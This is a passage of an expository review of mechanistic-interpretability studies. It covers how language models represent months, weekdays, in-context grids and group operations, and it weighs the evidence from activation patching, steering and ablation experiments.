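The model adds the month and the number in the feed-forward part of layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the word "August" throughout the network, but at the last position it did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition was complete.

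They also patched between calendar questions and plain sums, replacing only the part of the hidden state that held the result. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months tended to make the model answer "February". In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make it answer 14 (or sometimes 114, for reasons that remain unclear). Patched states for totals of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both totals correspond to March and would share one position on a circle of months. The model must therefore be storing the total on something other than that circle at this stage.

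Numbers have their own circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but none with the calendar's period of 12. Addition depends mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues switched these neurons off, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%, but it fell only to 86% when they switched off all the other neurons in that feed-forward layer. The model uses the same 28 neurons for weekdays and hours.

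The two steps can also fail separately. When the model answered questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, patching showed that it had often computed the right total, here 30. In those cases, the error must have come from converting the total to a month, a step the researchers have not analysed.

These findings do not contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues. If moving August to November's place on the circle makes later layers treat it as month 11, adding six gives month 17, which is May. The circle can therefore encode which month the question mentions even if the addition happens elsewhere. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

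### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked whether the shape of hidden states affects what a model outputs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", took hidden states from layer 28 of 32, and averaged them over all questions with the same correct answer. The average for Friday therefore includes both "four days after Monday" and "two days after Wednesday". They then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order.

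They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. This curve is also a loop, because the model gives most of its probability to one day and much of the rest to that day's neighbours. They called the first curve the activation manifold and the second the behaviour manifold, and compared distances on them.

| Concept | Correlation with distance along the activation curve | Correlation with straight-line distance |
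|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Even if all seven hidden states were equally far apart, with no ring at all, a curve drawn through them in calendar order would make Monday twice as far from Wednesday as from Tuesday. If the second curve also visits the days in calendar order at roughly equal intervals, the distances along the two curves must agree. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a flat circle, their straight-line distances would correlate at about 0.99 with the number of days between them. The measured 0.89 suggests that the hidden states are some way from forming such a circle.

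In steering experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the hidden state from one day's average to another's, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's preferred answer passed through the days in between when the state followed the curve. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and the outputs were less like any the model normally gives. By their measure, the total departure from the behaviour curve for weekdays was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

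Some of this advantage is built in, because a curve from Monday to Thursday goes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line misses them. To avoid this problem, the researchers also worked in reverse, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, these states followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. The match was poorer for ages (0.47 against 0.24).

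At layer 28, the model has finished the addition and is close to producing its answer, and the averages are grouped by that answer, not by the day in the question. The steering results therefore show that the geometry of answers near the output affects the probabilities the model assigns. They are not evidence about its token embeddings or how it did the addition.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model at layer 2, on the word for the day itself. The output stayed almost the same while the hidden state was near one day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. Steering at layer 28 gave smooth changes, as it had for Wurgaft and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents seven separate days that happen to lie in a circle, and that the positions between them have no meaning.

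Engels and colleagues suggested that the stretches of the ring between neighbouring days might represent the time of day, because "very early on Monday" moves the hidden state slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found that such shifts were at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. It changed by one to two hours when they made an equally large change in a direction outside the ring, which they had derived from early and late times.

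Hidden states don't fall between days on the circle when the day is uncertain, either. When a sentence said that a flight leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the hidden state mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle.

The steps may partly reflect the model's vocabulary, which has a separate token for each day and none for anything in between. When Gupta and colleagues left the names of the days out of the output, the pattern became weaker but did not disappear. Separate states are also unusually easy to find with weekdays, and the researchers suggest repeating the tests on something that varies continuously, such as colour.

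## Relations that are given only in the prompt

A model can store the order of the weekdays, which is the same in every prompt, but not a made-up map that changes from one prompt to the next. Token embeddings cannot hold such a map, just as they could not hold the rankings that Geerts and colleagues changed for every sequence. If a geometric arrangement explains the model's answers about the map, it must be in the hidden states.

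### A map in the hidden states

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a word above, below or beside the last one, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of visited words ("apple bird milk sand sun plane opera" and so on). The prompt didn't mention a grid. The model's score at each point in the list was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

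They then averaged the hidden states for each word over its recent occurrences and plotted the 16 averages with PCA. With a long enough walk, the averages at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid. When the researchers placed words on a ring, the averages formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, presumably because both are fruit, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the made-up ring. Other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

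The new arrangement can exist alongside the stored one. When the words were weekdays in a shuffled order, the calendar ring stayed in the first two principal components and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first and the shuffled order later.

As the walk got longer, the Dirichlet energy of the hidden states reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the reorganisation "allows the model to perform well" on the task. Their conclusion implies that later layers use the arrangement, which the timing alone cannot establish.

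### Recalling what came next

The model can also solve this task without a map. Every word that has followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so the model only has to find earlier occurrences of "apple" and predict whatever came next. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that Llama does exactly this. An induction circuit needs two kinds of attention head:

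1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. If the walk contains "apple bird", the hidden state at "bird" now records that "apple" came before it.
2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head in a later layer looks for positions with that record. It finds "bird" and raises its score.

If "house" has also followed "apple", the model can divide the probability between "bird" and "house".

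The grid has 24 links, or 48 counting both directions, so a walk of 1,400 words crosses each link about 29 times in each direction. By then the prompt has shown every link directly, so success on this task is not relational generalisation, whichever mechanism the model uses.

Park and colleagues had considered and rejected memorisation. They calculated how often a model would be right if it needed to have seen the current word once, or twice, and found that Llama's accuracy followed neither curve. With 50 words, their formula gives each word an 87% chance of having appeared at least once in the first 100. The mismatch rules out only perfect recall after one or two sightings. An induction circuit that becomes more reliable with each repetition would improve more slowly than perfect recall.

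To test the explanation, Arditi gave the model random sequences that repeat, ranked its 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behaved like each type, and set the outputs of the top-ranked ones to zero.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the grid |
|---|---|
| none | about 90% |
| 32 random heads | about 85% |
| top 4 induction heads | about 60% |
| top 32 induction heads | about 40% |
| top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% |
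| top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% |

Random guessing among the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 20%. Accuracy still rose with the length of the walk when the induction heads were disabled, but it plateaued when the previous-token heads were disabled.

After the top 32 induction heads were removed, plots of the hidden states still showed a clear grid, although accuracy had more than halved, so a grid in the hidden states is not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads broke up the grid and also lowered accuracy. Arditi concludes that the grid is a by-product of the way the model solves the task. The ablations are consistent with this, but they don't show that the model can do without the grid, because none of them removed it while leaving accuracy high.

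### How averaging draws a grid

A previous-token head adds something about the preceding word to each hidden state, and in a random walk that word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for a word becomes roughly

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (the average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i)

Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before the mixing and a clear 4 × 4 grid after it.

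Random vectors of that size are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so every pattern of values over the 16 words has about the same variance before mixing, and PCA does not rank any pattern clearly above the others. Mixing makes the variances unequal, because averaging over neighbours preserves smooth patterns and cancels jagged ones. If averaging multiplies a pattern by μ, the whole step multiplies the pattern by 1 + μ and its variance by (1 + μ)².

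The calculation is exact if a word at the edge of the grid counts itself in place of each missing neighbour. One pattern then depends only on the column, with these values from left to right:

0.924, 0.383, −0.383, −0.924

A word in the second column has the value 0.383. Its left and right neighbours have the values 0.924 and −0.383, and the neighbours above and below both have 0.383. The average of the four neighbours is 0.327, which is 0.854 times the word's own value. The same factor applies in every column, so μ is 0.854.

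| Pattern over the grid | μ | Variance after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| the same value everywhere | 1 | 4 |
| changes from column to column | 0.854 | 3.44 |
| changes from row to row | 0.854 | 3.44 |
| column pattern times row pattern | 0.707 | 2.91 |
| the most jagged pattern | −0.707 | 0.09 |

PCA removes the first pattern when it subtracts the average. The next two patterns become the first two principal components. Plotting one against the other places each word by its column and row values, which forms a grid. The grid may be rotated because the two variances are equal. These components hold 28% of the variance, compared with 13% for any two before mixing. As with the chain of overlapping vectors, an orderly plot can leave out most of the variance.

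The derivation also accounts for some of the distortion in the real plots, where words near the edge are squeezed together. The column values above are 0.54 apart at the edges and 0.77 apart in the middle, even though every word is equally frequent in this calculation. Park and colleagues instead attribute the squeezing to the random walk visiting edge words less often.

A deep network can repeat the mixing in many layers. Five rounds would raise the two components' share of the variance from 28% to 72%. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) develops a full theory of this kind. They assume that attention goes to earlier occurrences of the same word, to its neighbours, to all words evenly or to the first token, and report that these four types cover more than 70% of the attention in the real model. They then prove that smooth patterns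 come to dominate as the prompt gets longer and the network deeper. Their theory takes the attention pattern as given, so it does not explain why training produces it.

Park and colleagues suggested that the model is in effect minimising Dirichlet energy. Yang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, think the energy falls because of the mixing. The mixing also explains why the energy never reaches zero, since the jagged patterns fade but the smooth ones remain, and these still differ slightly between neighbours.

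Arditi acknowledges that the simple version does not easily explain the timing. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words. A shortage of words to average does not obviously explain the delay, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 tokens in 16 parallel prompts, however long the walk. Yang and colleagues propose that attention averages over all the earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours, so each hidden state gets steadier as the walk goes on. The grid would then sharpen gradually, but Park and colleagues describe a sudden change. They compare it loosely to percolation, in which adding links one at a time suddenly joins a scattered network together. The analogy fits the ring better than the grid, because the ring prompts list separate pairs, while the links crossed by a single walk on the grid are always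 connected.

Arditi lists other simplifications. A real attention head first multiplies the previous token's vector by a matrix that keeps only part of the information, then adds the result instead of the whole vector. The ablations also cover only one model and one grid.

### Whether the model uses the grid

In an intervention they describe as rudimentary, Park and colleagues changed only the first two principal components of the hidden state of the last word in the walk, to match those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. Random changes had no effect.

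These components influence the prediction. But an induction head also has to identify the current word before it can find earlier occurrences, and it may read the word's identity from the same components. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model finds neighbours by their nearness on the map.

Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, used ablation instead. Removing three directions that contained the grid cut accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions made no difference. Switching off 32 of the copying heads cut accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid as well cut it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how these heads help, though not all of it. However, the control is weak because three random directions out of 4,096 contain hardly any of the differences between the words.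 Removing the grid may have lowered accuracy just by making words such as "apple" and "bird" harder for the model to tell apart.

Ransome also found that when the same words appeared in different places on the grid, the grid occupied almost unrelated directions in the hidden states. This supports the averaging account, which predicts that the directions depend on which words' vectors are mixed together.

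Wurgaft and colleagues applied their steering method to a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder learned from the prompt. They fitted a curved surface through the average hidden states and moved along it. This took the model's outputs through the positions in between, and could change the row without changing the column. Moving in a straight line made the outputs jump. Distances along the surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along a similar surface fitted to the outputs. For straight-line distances between hidden states, the correlation was 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder.

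This is better evidence of a causal role because it involves many intermediate positions, but part of the result comes from the method, as it did with weekdays. If a real grid is coloured like a chessboard, every valid next word is on the opposite colour from the current word, so adjacent words never have a valid next word in common. Correct predictions for adjacent words therefore don't overlap, so the smooth order of the output surface must come partly from the fitting.

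### A second task on the same map

A map is useful because it helps answer questions other than the one that produced it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" in a given context if it is present but has no causal effect on the response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, and first confirmed that the models' hidden states came to resemble these maps.

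In the first experiment, the models had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when the walk was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it, but did poorly when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. Longer walks did not help. The hidden states reflected the map about equally well in both cases.

An induction circuit would probably fail in this way because it matches the current token with earlier occurrences, and in the second case the current token is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk. Lepori and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the models may also have had trouble with the instructions.

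The second experiment comes closer to relational generalisation. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The words in such a pair were never adjacent in the walk, so the model could not copy the answer from it. Models got about 40% right on the 4 × 4 grid and generally did worse on larger grids.

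Even 40% may overstate how much the models used the map. Only eight words on a 4 × 4 grid have another word two places below them, and the prompt used six of these pairs as examples. That leaves three words that appear in neither the examples nor the question, so a model that picked one of them at random would be right a third of the time. For the rule "one place below", choosing any word that had been adjacent to the question word in the walk would also score 33%.

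When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so they were not simply failing to understand the rule. In the original version, the words' hidden states in the examples reflected the map less well than their hidden states in the walk. The models thus seem to lose part of the arrangement when the same words appear in a new task.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which can write out their reasoning before answering. These models did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Stronger models have come out since, and the best may no longer fail on grids. A model that writes down a map can read it back as text, so its success is weak evidence about the geometry of its hidden states.

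### One error that reverses every answer

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a task that does require inference. The model is given one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and is told how much money it has won. From time to time, all the correct answers switch sides without warning. After a switch, a model that has learned that the answers switch together can infer from one mistake that the other three have changed too, while a model that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on every one.

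Llama and Qwen models showed this kind of inference in 16.2% of sessions. In those sessions, their hidden states encoded which set of answers applied more uniformly across words. A linear decoder trained to recognise the current set from two of the words was right 85% of the time on the others, compared with 75% in sessions without inference. The shift from one set to the other also pointed in more similar directions for different words. The hidden states identified the words themselves almost equally well in both kinds of session.

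This evidence is correlational, but Zeng and Wang also intervened in training. They penalised the model when the difference between the two sets pointed in different directions under different conditions, and did the same for the two responses and the two outcomes. They added no training on the correct answers as text. Inference then appeared in 43.2% of sessions, and accuracy on the first question after the telltale mistake rose from 45% to 63%. The penalty had little effect on the lower layers and worked much better on the middle or higher layers.

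This is the most direct evidence that an arrangement of hidden states can help a language model infer something from its prompt. The penalty does give the model extra information, though, because computing it requires labels for which set of answers is in force. Learning to track the current set might help whatever shape the representation takes. Training that made the set just as easy to decode, but without parallel directions, would be a good comparison. (Ordinary training on examples of the task worked better still, with inference in 76.1% of sessions, and it made the directions more parallel without being told to.)

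### Algebra with letters that change their meaning

The networks that learned modular addition could give each number a permanent place on a circle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, made this impossible by changing what the tokens stand for from one sequence to the next. Their sequences consist of facts such as "kb = i", where each letter stands for a member of a group.

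A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, like the hours on a clock under addition. Regrouping never changes the result, one member (the identity) leaves all others unchanged, and every combination can be undone. Groups that work like clock addition are called cyclic. Todd and colleagues trained models on cyclic groups with 3 to 10 members, and on three groups of rotations and reflections of a polygon, where the order of the two members can matter. A sequence may mix facts from several groups. Only 16 letters are available, so "k" might be the identity in one sequence and a reflection in the next.

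They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts. By the end of a sequence, the model can answer about 90% of questions by copying an earlier fact, so they also tested it on questions whose answer had not appeared in either order. Given enough facts, it got nearly all of these right.

The model did about as well on the three eight-member groups (of the five that exist) that were not in its training data. On tables that follow none of the rules of a group, its accuracy collapsed. Its success on the new groups is relational generalisation, and arranging the token embeddings by the relation cannot explain it. The embeddings still have to be distinct, or the model could not recognise a letter when it appears again.

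Todd and colleagues proposed five strategies and built test sequences whose prompts contained the facts each strategy needs. The examples in this table come from a group with four members, b, k, m and t, which behave like 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a four-hour clock.

| Strategy | Question | Useful facts | Answer | Model's accuracy with 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying | km | km = t | t | 100% |
| copying the reverse | km | mk = t | t | 98% |
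| identity | bm | bk = k | m | 99% |
| cancellation | km | kk = m, kb = k, tm = k, mm = b | t | 97% |
| association | km | tt = m, kt = b, bt = t | t | 60% |

One attention head in the last layer does most of the copying. When the researchers patched its output from a sequence that contained the answer into one that did not, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The head copies from the exact fact if the sequence contains it, and otherwise from the reversed fact, even if the result is wrong. For some polygon groups the reversed fact gives the wrong answer, and when the researchers inserted a false fact, the head also raised the score of the false answer.

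Identity questions need two heads. For "bm", one head raises the scores of both b and m. The other, the copying head in a second role, uses the earlier fact that b left k unchanged to lower the score of b, so the model answers m. The hidden states that combine these outputs fall into two clusters, one for questions that include the identity and one for the rest. Moving the hidden state of a question without the identity into the first cluster made the model favour both letters in the question about equally. When the researchers also inserted a false fact that made one of those letters look like the identity, the model answered with the other.

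Cancellation works as in a sudoku, because each member of a group appears exactly once in every row and column of the group's table. For "km", the facts that begin with k already have m and k as answers, and those with m in second place have k and b, so only t is left. The model has to keep track of two sets, the letters that belong to the same group and the answers already used. Todd and colleagues found a 16-dimensional part of the last attention layer's output that carries the first set. When they replaced it with the same part from another sequence, the model gave the answer predicted by the swap 99.8% of the time. They used the same method to find a second part that carries the used answers. They located both parts by searching for ones that produced these effects, so the results show that the information can be separated but don't rule out other descriptions of it.

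Where copying was impossible, the model averaged 87.3% over sequences of different lengths. Identity, cancellation and association together could account for 84.7%, which leaves little of its success unexplained. Todd and colleagues call these strategies symbolic, in contrast to the circles of earlier studies. The hidden states still have some geometry, such as the two clusters, but it separates types of question rather than giving each letter a position.

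The model is weakest at association, which it also learned last. In the table's example, it would have to work out that k combined with m is k combined with tt, that kt is b, and that bt is t. A network that has placed numbers correctly on a circle follows the associative rule in every answer without searching for such facts, because angles add up to the same total however they are grouped. Todd's model has to find the right facts in the prompt and carry the intermediate result from one to the next within four layers.
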